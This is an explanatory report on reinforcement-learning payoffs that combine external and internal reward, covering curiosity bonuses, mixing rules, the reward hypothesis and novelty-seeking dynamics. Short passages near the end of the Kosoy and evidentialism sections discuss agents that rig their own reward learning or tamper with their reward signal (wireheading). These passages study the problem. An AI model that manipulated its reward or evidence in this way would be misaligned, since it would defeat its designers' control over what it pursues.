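# Payoffs that combine external and internal reward in learning agents

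## What do payoff, external reward and internal reward mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a program or a simulated animal) improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. In the usual description, this reward is external, meaning that it comes from outside the agent, such as a score in a game or a pass or fail on a test. Since the early 1990s researchers have also built agents that compute part of their reward from their own states, for example from their prediction errors. These agents act on a payoff that combines this internal reward with external reward.

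The idea of internal reward owes a good deal to animal psychology. Clark Hull's drive theory, influential in the 1940s and 1950s, held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association, and that relieving a need is what rewards an animal. Some behaviour did not fit this theory. Barto (2012) recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats would, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. If exploring and looking are rewarding in themselves, something inside the animal must make them rewarding.

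### The learning loop

In a simple example, a small robot fetches cans of fuel for a workshop. It moves between three places in a row: a dock, a corridor and a store where the cans stand. At every time step the robot is in a *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Here the robot's position is enough. The robot chooses an *action*: forward, back, wait or, in the store, pick up a can. The world then moves to a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, which is 10 for picking up a can and 0 for anything else. The run ends when the robot picks up a can. The robot's *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process if the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

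The robot should care about more than the next number, since the first two moves towards the store earn nothing. What it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from the dock to the store and picks up a can receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it takes one extra step on the way, the return drops to 7.29. The best return is 9 from the corridor and 10 from the store.

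The robot starts without these figures and has to estimate them. The table or neural network that holds its estimates is its *value function*. Estimates can be for states, written V(s), or for actions taken in states, written Q(s, a). The second form is useful because the agent can act simply by picking the action with the highest number. A state's value can differ greatly from its reward. For example, the corridor never gives any reward, but a well-trained robot values it at 9.

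Many algorithms learn such estimates by the *temporal-difference update*, which corrects an earlier estimate by means of the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state just left, s′ the state just reached, r the reward received on the way, and α the step size, which sets how much of the error each update corrects. If the robot currently values the corridor at 4 and the store at 8, and moves from the corridor to the store without receiving a reward, the target for the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. This is 3.2 above the old estimate, so with α at 0.5 the estimate rises by half of that, to 5.6. Next the robot picks up a can. The reward is 10 and nothing follows, so the store's estimate rises from 8 to 9. On the following run the corridor's target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and its estimate rises to 6.85. The reward for the can now affects the corridor's estimate too,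 and after enough runs the two estimates settle near 9 and 10. Q-learning, the version for actions, works the same way but uses the highest Q in the new state in place of V(s′).

This arithmetic doesn't depend on where r came from. A number computed from the robot's own surprise would be used in the update the same way as the 10 for a can.

### From a critic outside to a critic inside

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, agent and environment, and puts a *critic* in the environment. The critic turns states into rewards. In the workshop, it might be a terminal by the door that registers each can and sends the agent a 10. Putting the critic outside the agent keeps the agent from setting its reward at will, so the reward defines a task. Barto notes that any bounded function from states to numbers gives a well-posed problem, and that the theory doesn't specify where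 the numbers come from. He considers this a strength because the same algorithms can then be used for many problems.

The diagram is misleading as a picture of an animal, though. Food is in the world, but the rat's brain produces the signal that drives learning. Barto therefore distinguishes a reward, which is an object or event such as food, from a *reward signal*, which is the number that reaches the learning machinery.

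He and his colleagues had redrawn the diagram to match, in work that ran from 2004 to 2010. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, divides the environment in two. The *external environment* is everything outside the organism. The *internal environment* is inside the organism but outside the component that learns from reward, and it includes the body's condition, the memories and accumulated knowledge, and the critic. Sensations pass from the external environment to the internal one, where the critic computes a reward signal. The learning component sends back decisions, which the internal environment turns into actions. Some decisions need not reach the external environment; Barto's examples are secreting a hormone and adjusting a processing parameter. A pat on the head is still a reward in the everyday sense, but in this scheme it is a stimulus that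 the organism itself converts into a reward signal.

The state becomes a pair, s = (s_int, s_ext), and both the internal and external state can influence what the organism does. Barto illustrates the role of internal state with an experiment on rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When the rats were no longer hungry, they ran more slowly at once, before they could find the food less rewarding.

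The revision adds structure to the old diagram without changing the algorithms, but it makes the word "agent" ambiguous. Barto uses "agent" only for the learning component and calls the robot or animal around it the "organism", whose boundary he leaves to common sense. Most other writers use "agent" for the whole robot or animal, including the learning component. From here on, "agent" has this wider meaning, and "learner" means the learning component.

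### Three tests of "internal"

Once the critic is placed inside the agent, it is no longer obvious what would count as an external reward. People use at least three different tests to distinguish "internal" from "external" reward.

One definition goes by location and counts a reward as internal if the agent's own machinery computes it. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that if the critic always sits inside the organism, then "all reward is intrinsic" and the definition can't separate the two kinds. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, reject it for the same reason. Oudeyer and Kaplan, however, do define internal and external by location in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, with rewards from social partners as their example of the external kind. The first two papers locate the reward signal, while Oudeyer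 and Kaplan locate the event that causes it. A parent's scolding, for example, happens outside the child, but the signal it sets off arises inside. Anyone who classifies rewards by where the event happens has in effect begun to ask what the reward depends on.

Barto's description of what can trigger a reward signal suggests a separate test, based on what the reward depends on. Some signals follow an outside event, such as a word of praise. Others need both an outside event and an inner condition, as when a thirsty animal drinks, and others need only inner activity, such as recalling a memory. The test holds everything outside the agent fixed and varies only what the agent remembers, predicts or needs, how confident it is, or how much it computes. If the reward changes, it is internal.

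Singh and colleagues built a simulated agent that illustrates the test. It moves about a playroom with a light switch, a bell and a few other toys, and receives a bonus when something striking happens, such as the light coming on. The bonus is τ(1 − P), where τ is a constant and P is the probability that the agent's own learned model assigned to the event. With τ = 1, the bonus for the light coming on is 0.9 when the model gives that event a probability of 0.1, and falls to 0.1 once the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The light and the room are the same in both cases and only the agent has changed, so the bonus is internal by dependence, even though a real light has to come on to trigger it.

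The remaining test is who chose the reward and for what purpose. Barto and Şimşek settle on a version of this test, calling a reward extrinsic if it comes from a function written for one particular problem, such as winning at backgammon or dispatching lifts, and intrinsic if the function is meant to help with a wide class of problems. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) likewise treats a reward as extrinsic when an expert supplies it specifically for the task. Knowing who chose the reward helps little with artificial agents, since a programmer writes both the curiosity bonus and the score. Knowing the purpose helps more, but the purpose depends on the maker's plans. Two robots could run identical code and earn identical rewards, yet the test would classify their rewards differently if one robot was bought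 for a single job and the other for many.

The tests give the same result for the terminal by the workshop door. Suppose we replace the terminal with a camera on the robot and a small onboard program that counts the cans on the workshop shelf and issues 10 for each new one. The task and the numbers stay the same, but the computation now happens on the robot.

| Reward | Location | Dependence | Authorship |
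|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal by the door issues 10 per can | External | External: cans delivered | External: written for this job |
| Camera on the robot issues 10 per can | Internal | External: cans delivered | External: written for this job |
| Penalty on board that grows as the robot's battery drains, added for this job | Internal | Internal: the robot's charge | External: written for this job |
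| Distant server issues a bonus when the robot's predictions fail | External | Internal: the robot's predictions | Internal: meant for learning in general |

Dependence is the most useful of the three for studying combined payoffs, so this report uses it to define both terms. An *external reward* is fully determined by events outside the agent, wherever it is computed. An *internal reward* is computed by the agent from its own states, whether or not an outside event is also needed. Fitting the camera doesn't change which behaviour is rewarded, while a surprise bonus can fade as the agent learns, even if the world stays the same. Anyone with access to the machine can also check the classification by experiment, without knowing what its maker intended.

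One drawback of this test is that it counts very little of what motivates an animal as external reward. Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a sated one, as Barto and colleagues point out, so the reward from eating is internal. The clear cases of external reward are mostly engineered, such as scores, deliveries and passed tests. The test is also harder to apply when an instrument is faulty. A smear on the robot's camera lens can change its count of cans even though no can has moved, and the lens is part of the robot. It seems best to say that the camera then measures an external reward wrongly, because a reward is internal only if it is supposed to reflect a state of the agent, such as its charge, memory or confidence, and the smear is just a measurement fault.

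"Internal" in this sense is broader than "intrinsic", the word most of the literature prefers. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when a person does it for its own sake. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's example, a child who does homework for fear of punishment is externally and extrinsically motivated, while one who does it for the pleasure of discovery is internally and intrinsically motivated. A child who hopes the homework will lead to a dream job is internally but extrinsically motivated, because the motive comes from the child but the goal is something other than the homework itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan don't count hunger as intrinsic either, since they reserve that word for rewards that depend on comparing pieces of information, as surprise does, whatever the information is about. Aubret and colleagues follow them and class hunger as internal but extrinsic. Barto and colleagues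 doubt that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic, and place rewards on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success.

The dream job also shows how easily a value can be mistaken for a reward. The child stays at the desk because of a prediction that something good will come, and in the learning loop that prediction belongs to the value function. Predictions can affect learning much as rewards do. In some algorithms, a rise in the predicted return strengthens the action that led to it, just as animals learn to work for a signal that has often preceded food. But the prediction is an estimate of future rewards, and those rewards don't become internal just because the estimate is inside the agent.

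### Payoff, reward, return and value

In game theory, a payoff is the number a player attaches to an outcome, which depends on what every player does. If two robots raced for a single can, an analyst could write down in advance what each pair of routes is worth to each robot. These numbers represent the robots' preferences and are part of the game's description. Barto observes that reinforcement learning skips the theory of how preferences become numbers and starts from a reward function that somebody has supplied.

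The other three terms are reward, return and value. A reward belongs to a single step, such as 0 in the corridor or 10 at the pick-up. The return is what a whole course of action yields from a given moment on, for example 9 for the direct route from the corridor. A value is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect, and it may be wrong, as the robot's 6.85 for the corridor was.

A *generalised payoff* is the agent's estimate of the total external and internal reward that will follow from an action. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers usually name the parts instead, and write of intrinsic, internal or subjective reward, or of an exploration bonus, added to an extrinsic or task reward. They have no fixed name for the sum. Aubret and colleagues describe the main practice as a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and Barto includes both in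 what he calls the primary reward function. Rewards for bodily need tend to appear under other headings, such as drive reduction and homeostasis, because many authors do not count them as intrinsic.

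## How can one payoff be defined as an estimate of both kinds of reward?

To turn the generalised payoff into a formula, write e for the external reward at a step, i₁, i₂ and so on for the internal rewards, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their mixing weights. The combined reward at that step is

R = e + w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + …

and the generalised payoff of an action a is the expected return of these combined rewards:

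payoff(a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | h, a]

E is the expectation, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The history h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and the bar means "given". The expectation also depends on what the agent does after a, so a complete definition includes the policy the agent will follow, usually the best one it can find. Penalties enter the formula as negative rewards.

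*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats reward as a function of the history, the latest action and the next observation, whereas in the textbook treatment the environment sends a designated reward signal. This definition covers external rewards such as a game score, which can be part of the observation. It also covers internal rewards such as novelty. The history matters most for these, since novelty depends on where the robot has already been.

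Suppose the workshop robot can fetch cans from either of two storerooms. Action A leads to the familiar one, with an expected external return of 5 and no novelty return. Action B leads to a room the robot has never entered, with an expected external return of 4 and a novelty return of 3. If w is the weight on novelty, the payoff of A is always 5 and the payoff of B is 4 + 3w. The two payoffs are equal at w = 1/3, which is the external return lost by choosing B (1) divided by the internal return gained (3). At a weight of 0.2, the payoff of B is 4.6, so the robot chooses A. At 0.5 it rises to 5.5, and the robot chooses B.

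If the first visit cuts the novelty of the new room to 1.5, the switching weight rises to 2/3, and a robot with a weight of 0.5 goes back to A. Its choice has changed, although its formula and weight have not. For this reason, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) point out in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an agent whose internal rewards change over time generally can't find an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that stays the same throughout. Adding a record of past visits to the state makes a fixed policy possible again, but it greatly increases the number of states. With two rooms and counts from 0 to 9 for each, every position of the robot becomes 100 states.

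Some learners never calculate a payoff before acting. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so the formula describes what training favours rather than a number the agent uses. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that even these methods are not "value-free".

### Uncertain futures and unseen rewards

The payoff is an estimate because the agent doesn't know what will happen. If the new storeroom has an even chance of holding a can worth 8 and otherwise holds nothing, its expected external return is 4, although no single visit yields 4. The agent also has to learn the odds from experience and may have them wrong. Estimating an internal reward such as novelty also requires the agent to predict its own future knowledge. A robot that expects 3 units of novelty from each of ten visits will predict a total of 30 before discounting.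 But if the novelty halves after each visit, the true total is just under 6.

An agent may also be unable to see the external reward even after earning it. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but will probably never see the result. One solution is to replace the true reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. Kosoy shows that this doesn't change any policy's expected utility, meaning its expected discounted total reward.

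The substitution does change *regret*, the usual measure of how well an agent learns. Bayesian regret is how much less the agent earns on average than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. In Kosoy's example, two hypotheses call for opposite actions, and the agent's observations don't depend on which hypothesis is true or on what the agent does. Suppose the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely. The agent then earns 0.5 per step on average forever, while the reference agent earns 1, so the regret is 0.5 per step. Under the substitute reward, both actions are worth 0.5 to both agents, so the regret is zero even though the agent still hasn't learned which hypothesis is true.

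Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards only to differences that the agent could in principle detect. She defines an *instrumental state* by the probabilities of what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. Two situations that the agent could not tell apart by any experiment, even statistically, count as the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously, and a 50–50 mixture of two states must have the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward the agent's situation had when the experiment began. The experiment is sure to end, though it may take a lot of time or resources.

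It may also destroy what it measures. In one of her illustrations, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to move manipulators that bend scrap metal inside a closed box. The sounds give only hints of the result. Opening a shutter shows the agent the metal but makes the manipulators thrash about and ruin the metal. The agent has to open the shutter sometimes to learn which lever movements work, but keep it closed most of the time so that the paperclips survive.

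A reward can be hidden even when the state is fully visible. Kosoy imagines a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but doesn't know which is heavier, so it has to weigh some balls to find out. She proves a limit on regret for cases like this, where the state is fully visible, there are no irreversible traps, and experiments have bounded average length. The proof uses an algorithm that picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and runs a reward-measuring experiment before picking again.

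Some behaviour that looks like curiosity needs no internal reward. For example, the sorting robot weighs a ball because the result will improve its external return later. Adding a novelty bonus would reward it twice for the same information.

An agent can also be uncertain about the whole reward function. It might then average several candidate functions, weighted by their current probabilities, a rule that *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses. This rule can fail if the agent's actions affect which candidate it ends up believing. Suppose that one course of action earns 5 under candidate 1 and 10 under candidate 2, and leads the agent to believe candidate 1. Another course earns 4 and 9, and leads the agent to believe candidate 2. The agent prefers the second course because it scores 9 rather than 5, even though it is worse under both candidates. The paper calls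 such a learning process riggable and proves that it can lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. An estimate of reward is therefore safe to maximise only if the agent can't choose what its evidence will support.

### Reward signals as evidence

Both Kosoy's agent and an ordinary learner aim at reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that people and animals aim at something else, and that their reward signals are only evidence of it. The payoff would then be an estimate in a further sense, because an agent with a perfect record of all its past and future reward signals could still be wrong about what it aims at.

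De Font-Reaulx starts from a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in humans. Reward has to be simple enough to match the innate signals that drive learning, such as the response to sweet food, but it also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number for both purposes, and he argues that neither of the usual accounts of human reward meets both requirements.

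According to *nativism*, reward consists of the innate signals that food, sex and bodily harm set off. This suits the learning algorithm well. But it implies that science, love and every other pursuit are means of getting more of these signals, and that the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. People treat behaviour of that kind, such as compulsive scrolling, as a disorder, and can resist it on reflection. According to the *goal-based view*, reward consists of achieving what a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. This fits ordinary talk about motives better, but it leads to a regress, because people seem to learn such goals, and learning needs a target, which the goals were meant to provide. It is also hard to see how things as different as a theorem and the taste of sugar could play the same part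 in a learning rule.

In de Font-Reaulx's *evidentialism*, the innate reward signal updates the agent's estimates of a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. He compares this with sight, where the signal from the retina updates a person's impression of how far away a chair is, but the impression is about the chair, not the retina. Information can therefore change an estimate without any reward signal. For example, someone who wants a doughnut might want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

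Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, had made a similar proposal with a longer example. A diner enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and concludes that they are good. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust and thinks less of them. Later the diner reflects that people feel disgust at eating insects whatever their values. Because this explains the disgust, the disgust is weaker evidence that the dish is bad, and the diner's opinion of it partly recovers. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. A standard temporal-difference learner doesn't do this last step, because it learns from each reward signal without considering what caused it.

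The formal model is a standard Markov decision process, except that a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent never observes the true parameter θ*. After each move it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the move and on θ, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief over the possible values of θ. It estimates the value of a move as the average of u_θ over those possible values, weighted by its belief. If the agent's model is correctly specified and the evidence doesn't mislead systematically, the belief concentrates on θ* and the estimate converges to the true value.

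An agent that can't do Bayesian calculations can use o in place of r in the temporal-difference update. De Font-Reaulx shows that this works if the signal is unbiased, meaning that its average for any given move equals the basic value of that move. For example, an apple with a basic value of 1 may produce signals of 0 and 2 equally often, and the errors cancel over time. The result holds for agents that keep a separate estimate for each state, under the usual conditions for such proofs, such as visiting every state repeatedly. The method fails if the true target is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar. If a pastry with a basic value of −1 always produces a signal of 2, more experience only makes the agent more confident in the wrong value. Internal rewards in machines can be biased in the same way. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett,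 2026) describes an environment in which policies that maximise certain exploration rewards miss information that other policies gain.

Evidentialism would also change how an agent should combine several signals. Suppose a meal's worth is 4 judging by taste and 6 judging by the feeling of fullness afterwards. If these are two separate rewards with equal weights, the total is 10. If they are two equally reliable readings of one quantity, the best estimate is about 5, and if taste has four times the variance of fullness, it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. The weights then reflect how far the agent should trust each signal rather than how much the signal matters. The payoff formula at the head of this section assumes separate rewards, so a designer who accepts evidentialism would need to replace its sum with a weighted average wherever two signals measure the same thing.

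De Font-Reaulx answers two objections. The first is that this is no longer reinforcement learning. He replies that the standard model is the special case in which the signal and the target are the same. The second is that the view seems to require objective values for the signals to be evidence of. He denies this, and defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He gives the example of an imagined person, Kurt, who pursues holiness. The theory can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. Wentworth and Lorell argue similarly in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that people can hold beliefs about their values much as they hold beliefs about a fictional character, whom they see only through a page or a screen.

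The reply explains Kurt's behaviour but weakens the convergence result, which requires a true θ* that the estimates approach. If no fact determines how holy an act is, Kurt's signals about it can be neither biased nor unbiased. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes value estimates accurate. Until that is settled, the convergence result applies only to agents whose designer has stipulated the target.

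Even when the target exists, the agent may be unable to identify it from its signals. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* studies an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and finds that such an agent can never distinguish the signal from what the signal refers to. Suppose one hypothesis is that clean floors are valuable and that a signal of 1 reports them, and another is that the signal of 1 is itself valuable. Both predict the same signals, so under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence changes their relative odds, as in Kosoy's unlearnable example. De Font-Reaulx expects a rational evidentialist agent not to tamper with its own signal, since that would only produce misleading evidence, but this follows only if the agent already favours the first hypothesis. The agent in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*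 (2016) also uses reward to learn what is valuable, but they needed to constrain its actions to remove the incentive to tamper.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz doubts the shared premise that a person's values can be found in any one such quantity. Aronowitz argues that it is incomplete to identify those values with either the expected value of actions or the intrinsic reward of outcomes.

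### Rules for mixing rewards

Researchers combine external and internal rewards in several ways, which differ in how far they assume that the two are comparable.

| Rule | Combined quantity | What it assumes about comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | e + w·i | One fixed exchange rate at every step |
| Convex combination | (1 − λ)e + λi | The same, and λ is easy to interpret only if the scales are similar |
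| Separate value estimates | V_ext + w·V_int | A fixed exchange rate between long-run totals |
| Gating | e + g·w·i, where g depends on another term | An exchange rate that varies and can fall to zero |

In a weighted sum, a weight of 1/3 means that three units of novelty always make up for one unit of external reward. The weight has no meaning apart from the units. If the storeroom's novelty of 3 is measured in bits, it is about 2.08 in natural units of information, and the switching weight rises from 0.33 to 0.48 even though the robot and the room haven't changed. A weight from one experiment is therefore of little use in another experiment with a different bonus.

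A convex combination gives external reward a weight of 1 − λ and internal reward a weight of λ, so the two weights add up to 1. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common approach. It ranks actions exactly as a weighted sum with w = λ/(1 − λ) does, so the storeroom choice flips at λ = 1/4. But raising λ also shrinks the external term, which disappears at λ = 1. This matters for algorithms that are sensitive to the size of rewards as well as their order.

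Convex combinations are easiest to justify when both terms are measured in the same units. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on a game in which each player has four coins and may put them in a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor and splits it evenly. At a factor of 1.5, each player gets 6 if both contribute and keeps 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 3 and the other gets 7. The external reward is the agent's actual winnings, and the internal reward is what the agent would win by playing against itself.

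Suppose an agent always makes the same choice, and its payoff weights its actual winnings by m and its imagined winnings by 1 − m. Against a contributor, contributing is worth 6 and keeping is worth 7m + 4(1 − m), or 4 + 3m, so contributing is better if m is below 2/3. Against a player who keeps the coins, contributing is worth 6 − 3m and keeping is worth 4, which gives the same limit. In the experiments, the agents learned with neural networks and saw only a noisy version of the factor. This noise reduced cooperation substantially, and the internal reward, like a reputation system, raised it again in games where interests partly conflicted.

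Aubret and colleagues mention summing value estimates as the alternative for cases where the two rewards need different settings. If both use the same discount factor and policy, adding the values gives the same result as adding the rewards first. But a designer might want external rewards to count even when they are far off, and novelty to count only when it is nearby. A reward of 10 that is twenty steps away is worth 8.2 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.2 at 0.9.

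Separate estimates of external and internal reward can be wrong if each is made as though the agent pursued only that reward. Suppose the left path at a fork gives 10 units of external reward and the right path gives 10 of novelty, which has a weight of 1. Two separate Q-learners would each estimate the fork's value at 10, for a total of 20, but the agent can take only one path and get only 10. To avoid this error, both learners must estimate the reward from the policy that the agent actually follows.

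Gating lets one term control how much another counts. For example, a designer could count the robot's novelty bonus in full when its charge is above 20 per cent and not at all below that, so that no amount of novelty would draw the robot away from the dock when its battery is low. The designer no longer needs a single weighting for all circumstances, but has to choose a threshold or a curve instead. As long as the gate depends only on the robot's state, the payoff is still one number per step, and ordinary algorithms can learn from it.

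### The case against a single number

All four rules produce a single scalar. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that one scalar is always enough, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis among the assumptions that the field should re-examine. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when it holds. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and proves that a reward function that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Few would dispute one of these, transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good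 as C. The other four exclude goals that someone might reasonably have.

*Completeness* requires that every two options be comparable. They may be equally good, as an apple and a banana might be, but they can't be incomparable, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are. *Independence* requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with some chance of A is at least as good as one with the same chance of B, provided the lotteries are otherwise identical. This excludes some ideas of fairness. The owner of two workbenches may think it equally good for either bench to get the only can, yet prefer to toss a coin for it. No reward assigned to the two outcomes can make the toss better than both outcomes.

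*Continuity* requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Absolute priorities break this rule. Suppose an agent puts avoiding a fire ahead of any amount of novelty, and must choose between a dull, safe day and a gamble that leads to either an interesting, safe day or a fire. It prefers the dull day if there is any chance of fire, and the gamble if there is none. No probability of fire makes the two equally attractive, and no finite mixing weight can express the priority. A very large penalty for fire comes close, but enough novelty can always outweigh it.

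The remaining axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, applies when the same step is added before two different histories. The strength of preference between the histories may shrink by a discount factor attached to that step, but it can't otherwise change. A preference for novelty violates this axiom. For example, a robot that has seen neither of two rooms may be indifferent between visiting the first and visiting the second. If a visit to the first room is added to the start of both plans, the robot prefers the plan that goes on to the second.

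A reward that depends on the whole history avoids this last problem. Bowling and colleagues note that the other four axioms are enough for such a reward, but that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. Storing visit counts in the state is a practical compromise. Absolute priority and fairness between outcomes are harder to accommodate, and a designer who wants either would do better to impose it as a separate constraint than to search for the right weight. Incomparability is the least pressing problem for a machine, since the robot must go to one storeroom or the other, although its choice doesn't show that a correct exchange rate existed.

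### Two options and a taste for novelty

Even a payoff that is perfectly well defined at every moment can produce behaviour that never settles. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2013), in *Unstable Dynamics of Intrinsically Motivated Learning*, demonstrated this with an agent that chooses again and again between two options. Each option has a remembered reward q and a novelty n, and the agent adds the two. A softmax rule turns the totals into probabilities:

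p₁ = exp[β(q₁ + n₁)] / (exp[β(q₁ + n₁)] + exp[β(q₂ + n₂)])

The parameter β sets how sharply the agent favours the higher total. With a lead of 1, an option has a probability of 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5. The quantities for the first option change over time as follows, and those for the second follow the same pattern:

rate of change of q₁ = W₁r₁p₁ − q₁/T_q

rate of change of n₁ = φ(1 − p₁) − n₁/T_n

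Remembered reward grows when the agent chooses the option and fades over a time T_q. Novelty grows, at a rate set by φ, while the agent neglects the option, and fades over a time T_n. The factor W₁ = 1/(1 + exp[(q₁ − q̄)/c]), where q̄ is the average of q₁ and q₂, reduces the credit the agent gives to rewards it has come to expect. It is close to 0 for an option that the agent already rates far above the average and close to 1 for one it rates far below. (The paper writes γ for c, but it is not a discount factor.) The payoff is backward-looking because q records past rewards and does not forecast future ones. The mixing weight is 1, but multiplying n by another weight would have the same effect as multiplying φ by that weight, so φ in practice acts as a mixing weight.

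Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky gave both options the same reward and simulated 500 units of time from random starting points.

| Parameter | Agent settles | Agent cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Choice sharpness β | 5 | 2 |
| Novelty rate φ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Saturation coefficient c | 1 | 4 |
| Rewards r₁ and r₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Reward memory T_q | 70 | 70 |
| Novelty memory T_n | 50 | 50 |

With the first set of values, the agent ends up choosing each option half the time. With the second, it keeps switching between favouring one option and favouring the other. While it favours option 1, its memory of reward from option 1 builds up and the novelty of option 1 declines. Meanwhile, option 2 becomes more novel, until its total exceeds that of option 1 and the probability of choosing option 1 falls quickly from near 1 to near 0. The same process then repeats with the options swapped.

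The paper reports these two patterns from simulation and doesn't derive the conditions for them. Linearising the equations around the even split gives a reason for the difference. Remembered reward reinforces a small lead for one option at a rate of β/4. Novelty pulls the agent back towards the even split at a rate of φβ/2, and saturation and forgetting add 1/(8c) + 1/T_q + 1/T_n to that pull. With the first set of values, the total pull is 2.66 and the reinforcement is 1.25, so the lead dies out. With the second set, the pull is 0.47 and the reinforcement is 0.50, so the lead grows. The even split is only just unstable for this second agent, which agrees with the paper's report that cycles were found only for relatively narrow ranges of parameters.

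Adding q and n assumes that they share a unit. In a follow-up, *Unstable Dynamics of Adaptation in Unknown Environment due to Novelty Seeking*, Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2013) process the two in separate channels and measure each in units of its own perception threshold, the smallest difference between two options that the agent can notice. One barely noticeable difference in reward then counts the same as one in novelty. This defines the exchange rate, but it doesn't follow that an agent should care equally about two differences because they are equally hard to notice.

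The follow-up replaces the attraction of novelty with an aversion to familiar options, changes the saturation rule, and derives exact conditions for the even split to be stable. These conditions depend on the strength of novelty seeking, Φ, and on the ratio τ of reward memory to novelty memory. At the reward settings in its main diagram, an agent with Φ below 0.5 sticks with one option or the other, depending on where it starts. Above 0.5, it settles on the even split if Φ is also greater than 0.5/τ − 1, and otherwise it cycles. Cycles therefore occur for Φ between 0.5 and 1.5 when reward memory is a fifth as long as novelty memory, but never when it is half as long. Near some of these boundaries, two patterns are possible at the same settings, and the agent's earlier behaviour determines which appears.

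When the rewards are equal, cycling doesn't reduce what the agent earns, since either option gives it 1. When they are unequal, novelty seeking could make the agent neglect the better option. The first paper's preliminary runs with unequal rewards produced similar swings. The follow-up reports that strengthening novelty seeking doesn't always have the same effect, and that under certain conditions it switches the agent from non-rational to strictly rational behaviour.

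## Which internal rewards come from learning about the world and controlling it?

The storeroom example gave the unfamiliar room a novelty of 3 without explaining how a robot would calculate that number. Researchers have proposed several formulas for internal reward. Most reward the agent for encountering what it can't yet predict or for having just learned something, and one, empowerment, rewards it for being able to control what happens next. Each formula requires different components inside the agent, and each can lead the agent to pursue something useless.

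### Prediction error

One formula pays the agent for being wrong. The agent keeps a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reward is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

i = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

If a robot expects a shelf 2 metres away and finds it 5 metres away, it earns a reward of 3, the size of its error. The robot's model then learns from the mistake, so the reward is smaller on the next visit. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as the original formulation of artificial curiosity. The formulation's weakness in unpredictable environments soon became clear.

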